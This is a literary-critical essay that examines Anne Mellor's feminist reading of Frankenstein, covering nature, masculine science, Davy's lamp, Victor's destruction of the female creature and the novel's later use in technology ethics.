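Victor certainly tries to control nature, but it is less clear that Mary Shelley condemns him for that and not just for abandoning what he made. Mellor (1988), in *Usurping the Female*, finds her evidence in the plot, where nature seems to take revenge. Victor has a slow fever every night while he works and a nervous fever for months afterwards. He falls ill again over the female creature, and by Mellor's reckoning he dies at twenty-five. It rains on the night of the awakening, lightning shows him the creature near Geneva, and a gale almost drowns him after he sinks the female's remains at sea. Mellor thinks this weather, which most readers take for ordinary Gothic scenery, shows "the power of nature to punish those who transgress her boundaries". She adds that people who love nature get health and peace of mind in return. Victor's brother Ernest, whom Elizabeth wants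 to become a farmer, is the only member of the family to survive.

The novel has few clear examples of nature rewarding those who respect it. Clerval loves scenery more than anyone else in the book, and the creature strangles him. Ernest is linked to farming only in the 1818 text; in the 1831 text he wants to be a soldier, and he still survives. Nature's punishments also fall on the innocent. Victor's mother dies of scarlet fever before he does any experiments, and several of Walton's sailors die of cold.

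Mary Poovey had already taken the opposite view in *The Proper Lady and the Woman Writer* (1984), calling nature in the novel "fatal to human beings and human relationships". For Poovey, the danger begins in the imagination. According to a summary on the Mary Shelley Wiki, a fan encyclopedia, she thinks Mary Shelley saw imagination as an appetite that grows "voracious" and looks for things to conquer unless domestic ties regulate it. On this view, the home protects people, and the Alps have no special power to heal.

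Mellor replies in a footnote that Poovey confuses Victor's view of nature with Shelley's and does not separate the first edition from the second on this point. The objection about Victor is partly fair, since he tells most of the story and does treat nature as dead material. But he also tells us about the storms and the fevers, and a critic who discounts his word when nature looks deadly can't very well rely on it when nature looks vengeful. Mellor would do better to cite the creature, who tells Victor in the 1818 text that the glaciers are his refuge and the bleak skies "kinder to me than your fellow-beings". Even this is weak praise for nature, since the creature is merely left alone there. Poovey seems closer to what happens in the book, though "fatal" is too strong for a landscape that also cheers Victor up whenever he goes walking with Clerval.

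### Nature as a woman

Waldman says that chemists "penetrate into the recesses of nature", and Victor later repeats his teacher's phrase about nature's hiding places. Mellor (1988), in *A Feminist Critique of Science*, reads this as a sexual metaphor in which nature is a passive woman whom men enter and possess. She traces the metaphor to the seventeenth-century scientific revolution. Francis Bacon, the statesman and philosopher who argued for experimental science, wrote of a power to "conquer and subdue" nature. The chemist Robert Boyle observed that "some men care only to know Nature, others desire to command her". Boyle thus drew Mellor's distinction 150 years before the novel, though she reads him as contemptuous of those who only want to know. Henry Oldenburg, later secretary of the Royal Society, said that true scholars pass "from Nature's antechamber to her inner closet".

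Mellor relies here on three scholars of science. From Carolyn Merchant's *The Death of Nature* (1980) she takes the historical claim that people once pictured the earth as a generous mother, and that when they began to picture it as passive matter, they felt freer to exploit it and did growing damage to the environment. From Brian Easlea she takes quotations from Bacon and the conclusion that many natural philosophers saw their work as a virile penetration of nature. Evelyn Fox Keller gives her a psychological explanation of why science seems male.

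Many historians have objected to this picture of Bacon. Peter Pesic argues, against some critics, that Bacon never recommended torturing nature and thought of an experiment as a wrestling match with a worthy opponent. Bacon also wrote that nobody can command nature except by obeying her. Merchant has defended her reading, and the dispute continues. Mellor says that Bacon's metaphor shaped English scientific prose in the eighteenth century, but one passage she quotes can't have done much to shape it, because it comes from a Latin text that Bacon never published. The passage, quoted in her 1987 essay, is Bacon's promise to bind nature "to your service and make her your slave". Keller quotes it too, citing a 1951 article by Benjamin Farrington whose title describes the work as "an Untranslated Writing of Francis Bacon".

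Mary Shelley did not need to take the metaphor from Bacon, however, because Davy used it too. In the 1802 lecture, quoted by Fairclough, Davy says of man and the earth that "he has penetrated into her bosom", to calm "the restlessness of his desires" or to increase his power. If this is the lecture she read in October 1816, she had seen the metaphor, and she gave it to Waldman and then to Victor. The gendered language is therefore there, but it is harder to say whether she meant it as a criticism, since writers of every kind called nature "she". Mellor does so herself. She credits Mary Shelley with challenging any science that defines nature as female, and then praises the novel for presenting nature as a "sacred all-creating mother" and Mont Blanc as "her". These positions are consistent only if Mellor's objection is that Waldman's metaphor makes nature passive, not that it makes nature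 female.

The 1978 Keller article that Mellor cites, as reprinted in *Discovering Reality* (Harding and Hintikka, 1983), does not contain the survey that Mellor describes. According to Mellor, Keller made a "psychological survey of physicists working at Harvard University" and found them estranged from their mothers, emotionally repressed and more at ease with objects than with people, a personality Mellor also sees in Victor. Keller's argument is mostly about childhood. A baby at first cannot tell itself from its mother and must learn that it is separate. Because mothers do most of the early care, closeness comes to feel feminine and detachment masculine. A boy has to separate twice, once to become a person and again to become a boy. A culture that prizes detached knowledge will therefore think of science as male, and science may attract people who are anxious about their independence, whether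 men or women. Keller repeats that she is describing beliefs about the sexes and does not claim that men are by nature more objective.

Keller's evidence about scientists takes up about a page and comes from older studies by Anne Roe and David McClelland, a literature she calls "admittedly problematic". McClelland showed a group of eminent scientists a picture of a mother and son, and 90 percent thought the two were going their separate ways, an answer that other people seldom give. Keller adds in a note that these scientists were all men, and that women scientists showed the same distance from their mothers, perhaps more strongly. If so, the trait is not especially male among scientists. Mellor also says that the physicists left the social results of their work to others, the part of the comparison that matters most for Victor, but Keller does not report this in her article.

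Keller's article can still support the more modest claim that people learn to think of detached knowledge as masculine, whether or not men are better at it. That claim is enough to justify the term "masculine science", but the article does not show that any actual scientist resembled Victor.

### Davy's lamp

In 1812 an explosion at Felling colliery, near Gateshead, killed 92 men and boys. Coal seams leak firedamp, a gas that is mostly methane, and the miners' own candles could set it off. Three years later a committee on mining accidents asked Davy for help. He had samples of the gas sent to London and measured which mixtures of it with air would explode. He found that the flame would not pass through fine wire gauze, because the metal draws off too much heat for the gas on the far side to catch fire. So he put a cylinder of gauze round an oil lamp. Firedamp could enter and burn inside,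 which changed the look of the flame and warned the miner, but the fire could not get out. Davy refused to patent the lamp.

Mellor's distinction between good and bad science must depend on something other than whether the science controls nature. By that test, Davy's safety lamp would be bad science, because he studied a natural process in order to stop it. He did so to benefit mining, an industry that literally penetrates the earth's bosom, to use his phrase. Yet almost nobody, surely including Mellor, would call the lamp bad science.

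Davy and Victor differ most in how they thought about what would happen next. Miners tried out Davy's lamp underground early in 1816, and he went on improving it, while Victor made no plan for the moment when his creature would wake up. Method can't distinguish them, because both men observed before they intervened. Victor spent days and nights watching how corpses decay. Motive doesn't distinguish them much better, since both wanted to help people and to be recognized for it. Davy hoped to save miners, but he quarrelled bitterly with the engineer George Stephenson over the credit, and Victor sought glory as well as a way to banish disease.

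The lamp's later history complicates this distinction. In 1835 a parliamentary committee reported that accidents had killed more miners in Durham and Northumberland in the eighteen years after the lamp was introduced than in the eighteen years before. More men were mining more coal by then, and although the lamp protected miners who used it properly, owners had also used it to open seams that had been too dangerous to work. A scientist who cares about consequences has to keep considering them after the invention is finished, and may need other people's help to address them.

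Mellor's wording varies on what makes science bad. She says that Mary Shelley deplored the idea that science should "manipulate and control rather than describe and understand", which is a point about method. Elsewhere in the chapter, she says that research produces monsters when scientists lack respect for nature and "a strong sense of personal responsibility" for what they make. The responsibility version has more support in the novel. Victor's own rule, which Mellor calls Mary Shelley's "moral credo", is that a study is unlawful if it tends "to weaken your affections" and to spoil simple pleasures. This rule would permit Davy's lamp but condemn an astronomer who altered nothing in the universe but neglected his children. Victor's examples, such as the enslavement of Greece and the destruction of Mexico and Peru, have nothing to do with experiments. Rauch (1995) similarly thinks that Victor's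 knowledge is remarkable, but that Victor can find nothing to admire in its result because he leaves out "nurturing and caring".

Mellor has one good reason not to accept this as enough. She says that even a loving Victor could not have saved his creature from other people's hatred, so it was wrong to make him at all. But that reason is also about consequences, since Victor could have considered before he began how people would treat a man eight feet tall.

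## Creating life without women, and what technology ethics took from the argument

In chapter 6 of her book, Mellor turns from Victor's methods to what his success would mean. A man who can make people by himself has no need of women. She argues that Victor usurps women's part in reproduction, and with it their "primary biological function and source of cultural power". His creature is male, and he destroys the only female he begins to make. Mellor sees no reason why the new species he dreams of should include women, and she counts this goal of "a society for men only" among the novel's deepest horrors.

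Mary Shelley says little about this species. Victor expects it to bless him "as its creator and source", but he doesn't say whether he will build every member by hand or let them breed. Rauch (1995), in *The Monstrous Body of Knowledge in Mary Shelley's "Frankenstein"*, assumes that Victor planned a female from the start and only feigns surprise when the creature asks for one. Both critics are filling a gap in the novel. Usurpation is a convincing account of what Victor's discovery makes possible, but a less convincing account of what he wants, because he also means to marry Elizabeth and dies without revealing his method.

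### Work and home

Mellor attributes Victor's coldness partly to the society he comes from. The novel's Geneva keeps men and women in separate spheres, with men doing public work and women staying at home as wives, nurses and servants. Elizabeth regrets that she can't travel as Victor does, and Victor remembers loving to tend her "as I should on a favourite animal". Men brought up this way learn to keep their work separate from their affections. In the manuscript Victor wishes to "procrastinate my feelings of affection" until he has finished, so he brings none to the laboratory. He never considers what life will be like for someone eight feet tall, and he feels no duty to the creature afterwards.

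Women suffer from the arrangement too. Elizabeth is right to defend Justine in court, but nobody with power has to listen to her. The public admires Elizabeth's generosity and turns on Justine more violently than before, accusing her of ingratitude.

Two other men in the novel suggest that a Genevan upbringing alone doesn't explain why Victor can't work and love at once. Victor's father gave up many of his public posts to educate his children. Clerval, a merchant's son from the same city, puts his studies aside to nurse Victor through months of fever.

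Mellor finds the alternative in the De Laceys' cottage. Felix and Agatha go hungry so that their blind father can eat, and they welcome Safie, whom Mellor calls "the incarnation of Mary Wollstonecraft", as a companion and an equal. To describe how they live, Mellor borrows a distinction from the psychologist Carol Gilligan's *In a Different Voice* (1982). An ethic of justice starts from rights and holds that "everyone should be treated the same", while an ethic of care starts from relationships and holds that "no one should be hurt". Gilligan associated justice more with men and care more with women. Mellor associates the ethic of justice with the Frankensteins, who let Victor go his own way for years, and the ethic of care with the De Laceys.

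The De Laceys fit this less well than Mellor suggests. She says that they share all work equally, but the creature reports that Felix was "constantly employed out of doors" while Agatha worked inside, which is a small-scale version of separate spheres. Felix ruined his family by helping Safie's father escape, out of anger at an unjust sentence. He also beats the creature. Mellor suggests that a mother might have welcomed the creature. Perhaps, but Agatha faints at the sight of him and Safie runs out of the cottage. The family's care for its own members did not extend to the stranger who needed it most. The creature himself asks for both of Gilligan's ethics when he tells Victor on the glacier that "thy justice, and even thy clemency and affection" are due to him above all others.

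Mellor is also inconsistent about self-sacrifice. She praises it in Clerval, and in the Russian ship's master who gives up his fiancée so that she can marry the man she loves. Yet when Victor's mother catches scarlet fever from Elizabeth and dies, Mellor sees "a patriarchal ideal of female devotion". Rauch reads the same scene as a lesson in how well nursing works, but he is quoting the 1831 text, in which the mother's "watchful attentions" save Elizabeth. In the 1818 text, Elizabeth is already recovering when Victor's mother goes in, so the visit doesn't save her.

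### Why Victor destroys the female creature

In Orkney, Victor fears that the female may be worse than the male creature, and that she may hate him or enrage him by leaving him for "the superior beauty of man". As "a thinking and reasoning animal", she may also refuse to keep a promise that the male made for her. If the two have children, those children might make the existence of the human species "precarious and full of terror", and Victor says he has no right to endanger humanity for the sake of his own peace.

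Mellor thinks Victor is rationalising. She writes that he truly fears "female sexuality as such": a woman with a will of her own, who could choose her mate, take him by force if she had to, and have children as she pleased. She reads Victor's tearing apart of the half-made female creature as an image of rape.

Some of this is well supported. Nothing Victor knows suggests that a female would be worse than the male, who was kind until people attacked him. *A Woman Writes the Fiction of Science* (Favret, 1992) points out that the creature never mentions children. He asks for someone to share a bed of dried leaves in South America, and Victor brings up breeding. Rauch adds that Victor could have avoided the danger by making his creatures infertile, which students new to the novel almost always notice. Victor never considers this, which is odd if children are what he dreads most.

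Other parts of Mellor's reading go beyond the text. Victor never imagines the female raping a man; he imagines her leaving, and worries about what the deserted male would do. He also fears malice, a broken bargain and mutual hatred, but these would be just as likely with a second male. Mellor quotes Victor's phrase "trembling with passion" but leaves out what comes just before it. He has seen the creature at the window and thinks "with a sensation of madness" of making "another like to him", so his rage is at least partly against the male.

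If Victor means what he says, the passage is about risk and consent. He admits that he doesn't know what he is making. He sees that nobody can bind a person by a promise made before she exists, and he asks whether he may endanger people not yet born to save himself. He should have asked all this about the first creature. Dying on Walton's ship, he describes his decision as a conflict of duties. He says he was bound to make the creature happy, but his duties to his "fellow-creatures" came first because more happiness and misery depended on them.

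A reader can accept that reasoning and still object to what Victor does. He breaks his promise in front of the creature and offers him nothing instead, not even his own company. He comes closest to treating the female as a person when he remarks on her consent, but he uses that as a reason to destroy her. So even at face value, the passage supports Mellor's claim that her independence frightens him. The stronger claim about sexuality needs evidence from elsewhere in the novel.

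Mellor reads the wedding night as evidence that Victor fears sex, since he sends Elizabeth to the bedroom alone and embraces her "with ardour" only after she is dead. Her body lies across the bed like the sleeper in Henry Fuseli's painting *The Nightmare* (1781), who has a demon crouching on her. Mellor identifies the grinning creature with that demon and thinks he carries out Victor's own wish to possess and destroy women. The likeness is close, though the critic William Veeder denied the connection because Elizabeth's hair half covers her face. But Victor has a simpler reason for sending Elizabeth away, since he expects to fight the creature and wants to spare her the sight. It doesn't occur to him that she could be the target, which fits Mellor's view that he is self-absorbed better than her view that he fears sex.

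### Bombs, test tubes and engineers

*Frankenstein* figured in arguments about technology before Mellor's chapters appeared. In *Fathering the Unthinkable* (1983), Brian Easlea, one of Mellor's sources on the history of science, used the novel to criticise the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Rose quotes him calling the novel "Mary Shelley's indictment of masculine ambition", and finds it curious that Mellor cites an earlier book of his but not this one.

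Mellor herself applies her argument to modern technology at the end of chapter 5. She says that gene-splicing and fertilisation outside the womb let people manipulate life in ways "previously reserved only to nature and chance", and she calls baby-breeding machines "only a matter of time and social will". She considers nuclear weapons far worse because they can destroy civilisation.

These examples have less in common than she implies. Doctors who fertilise an egg in a dish still need a woman's egg and womb, and the people who ask them to do it usually want the child very much, whereas Victor did without a woman and didn't want the creature he made. Victor could also have brought his creature up better, but nobody can bring up an atomic bomb, so its makers' duties were to the people it might kill.

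Rauch drew a different lesson. He thinks Victor has no idea what his knowledge is for, but denies that the creature is repugnant or that making him was a transgression in itself. Characters who know far less than Victor save lives. The creature revives a drowning girl, and Walton revives the frozen Victor with brandy, blankets and soup. Victor never tries to revive anyone, although the creature strangles his victims and Aldini had recommended galvanism for people who had just suffocated. This criticism is fairest in Elizabeth's case, since William had been dead for days before Victor reached Geneva. Victor also works in secret, so nobody can correct him or use the techniques he must have invented. Rauch wants scientists to be more careful and open, but does not argue that they should know less.

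Mellor returned to the subject in "Frankenstein, Gender, and Mother Nature", her essay in the 2017 MIT Press edition of *Frankenstein* for scientists and engineers, which the National Science Foundation funded. Perkowitz (2018) describes the essay in *Frankenstein Turns 200 and Becomes Required Reading for Scientists*. Mellor still holds the main claims of chapter 6, that Victor tries "to have a baby without a woman" and that he destroys the female creature because he fears her sexuality.

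Other contributors reach conclusions about responsibility without mentioning gender, to judge by Perkowitz's account. Josephine Johnston of the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, distinguishes the duty to take care of something from being the cause of an outcome, and thinks Victor shirks both kinds of responsibility. The philosopher Heather Douglas returns to the Manhattan Project, but where Easlea blamed masculinity, she blames the scientists' isolation from society and "technical sweetness", the pleasure of seeing the pieces of a problem fit together. Her explanation would apply equally to women scientists. The historian Jill Lepore, in a remark quoted on the personal site moonspeaker.ca, objected that the edition strips out "nearly all the sex and birth", which may be fair to the other essays but not to Mellor's.

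Few works clearly borrow Mellor's distinction between good and bad science. Guston and colleagues recommend their edition for an era of synthetic biology, artificial intelligence, robotics and climate engineering, but they don't connect these fields with her argument. Perkowitz links the novel to AI through an essay by Jane Maienschein and Kate MacCord, who argue that Victor made a complete body and forgot that a human being has to develop. Perkowitz compares this with Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to build a machine with a child's mind and then educate it. The comparison concerns upbringing more than masculine science. The most obvious debt to Mellor is in a study guide, crossref-it.info's *Frankenstein Contents*, which teaches students to associate good and bad science with "masculine and feminine attitudes".

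### Do not make it, do not dominate, take care of it

People who apply the novel to technology often treat three pieces of advice as one: do not make such things, do not seek to dominate nature, and care for what you have made. These can conflict, since someone who follows the first will have nothing to care for, and a doctor can control nature a great deal while taking excellent care of a patient.

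Mellor gives some support to each lesson. She comes close to the ban when she writes that Victor violates nature's "sacred hiding places" and that an unnatural method must produce "an unnatural being". The best evidence for a ban in Mary Shelley's own words is in the 1831 introduction, which readers of the 1818 text did not have, where she writes that "supremely frightful would be the effect of any human endeavour to mock" the Creator's work. Mellor's chapter 5 is mainly about the advice against domination, which she bases on how Waldman and Victor talk about nature. Mellor supports the lesson about care when she condemns Victor's "failure to parent his own child" and asks scientists to take responsibility for what they produce. This last lesson has by far the most support in the novel, since the creature argues for it at length and the dying Victor admits the duty.

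Whether fertilisation outside the womb is acceptable depends on which lesson is drawn from *Frankenstein*. If the lesson is that people should not create life artificially, it is forbidden. If the lesson is that creators must care for what they create, it is permitted, provided that somebody wants the child. If the lesson is that science should not be used to dominate others, the answer depends on who controls the clinic.

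### Objections to the warning

Hageman (2013), in *Dismembering the Cautionary Cliché*, complains that "Frankenstein" has become a label for any science that frightens people, as in "Franken-foods", and names Mellor and Easlea among the critics who encourage this by reading the novel as a warning. He shows that Mary Shelley keeps undermining the warnings. For example, Victor's chief regret about reading the occult writer Cornelius Agrippa is that his father dismissed the book without explaining that modern science had overtaken it, which is a complaint about too little scientific education. This evidence counts heavily against the ban, but not against the advice to care. Hageman goes too far when he argues that an author who wanted to lead people away from science should have kept quiet, because by that reasoning nobody could write a warning about anything.

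Mellor cites an 1824 speech in Parliament by the foreign secretary, George Canning, who opposed freeing the slaves in the West Indies. Six years after Frankenstein was published, Canning compared a freed slave to the creature, with a giant's strength and no sense of right and wrong. To make this comparison, he had to ignore the middle of the book, where the creature reasons about right and wrong better than his maker does.

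Favret objects to the idea of nature behind Mellor's argument. She counts Mellor among the critics who treat the female body as simply natural, and replies that Mary Shelley's writing is "no more natural than Victor's experiments". Shelley also wanted to affect her readers physically, to "curdle the blood, and quicken the beatings of the heart", and the *Quarterly Review* complained of passages that "make the flesh creep". If artificial creation were Victor's crime, Shelley would be guilty too. This is another good argument against the ban on artificial creation, but it doesn't affect the duty of care, because a novel doesn't suffer when its author neglects it.

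Calling care feminine also risks implying that women should go on doing the caring. Mellor saw this problem, and in a note criticising Veeder she describes masculinity and femininity as "socially constructed gender roles" and says that treating them as innate reinforces stereotypes. Her reply works well for care, because her main examples of it include three men, Clerval, Felix and the Russian ship's master, though this makes it harder to see why she calls the ethic female. It works less well for usurpation, because there she treats childbirth as women's biological function and the source of their power. If gender roles are learned, women could find power elsewhere, and a machine that carried babies might even free them.

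In her 1995 essay, Rose argues that each feminist reading of the novel followed the reproductive politics of its time. Moers published hers a year after the US Supreme Court legalised abortion, when some feminists hoped for artificial reproduction. One of them, Shulamith Firestone, called pregnancy "barbaric". Over the next decade, critics making careers in universities still run largely by men turned from the mother's body to theories of language. By the mid-1980s American women had lost some of their access to abortion, and radical feminists such as Gena Corea and Robyn Rowland saw the new reproductive technologies as a male takeover of birth. Rose finds their language in Mellor's chapter on usurpation. In 1993 two more essays read the novel as a critique of masculinity, soon after Robert Bly's *Iron John*, a book about men's lost manhood, became a bestseller.

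Marge Piercy's *Woman on the Edge of Time* (1976), a novel that both women mention, fits this thesis well. In it, people grow babies in a mechanical "brooder", and each child has three mothers, at least one of them a man. A character explains that women gave up the power of birth in return for equality. Piercy presented this society as a feminist utopia, but twelve years later Mellor, also a feminist, listed the book beside Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* as a warning of what may be coming.

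Rose explains why critics noticed certain things when they did, but not whether they were right. Her thesis is also rather easy to confirm, since every decade has some dispute about reproduction. Easlea fits it awkwardly, because he assumed a feminist reading of the novel in 1983 out of worry about the arms race. Rose deals with him in a note, as someone who was not writing as a literary scholar. Mellor shared his worry, and cites Jonathan Schell's *The Fate of the Earth* and two television films about nuclear war, *The Day After* and *Threads*. Nuclear weapons probably shaped her reading at least as much as reproductive technology did.
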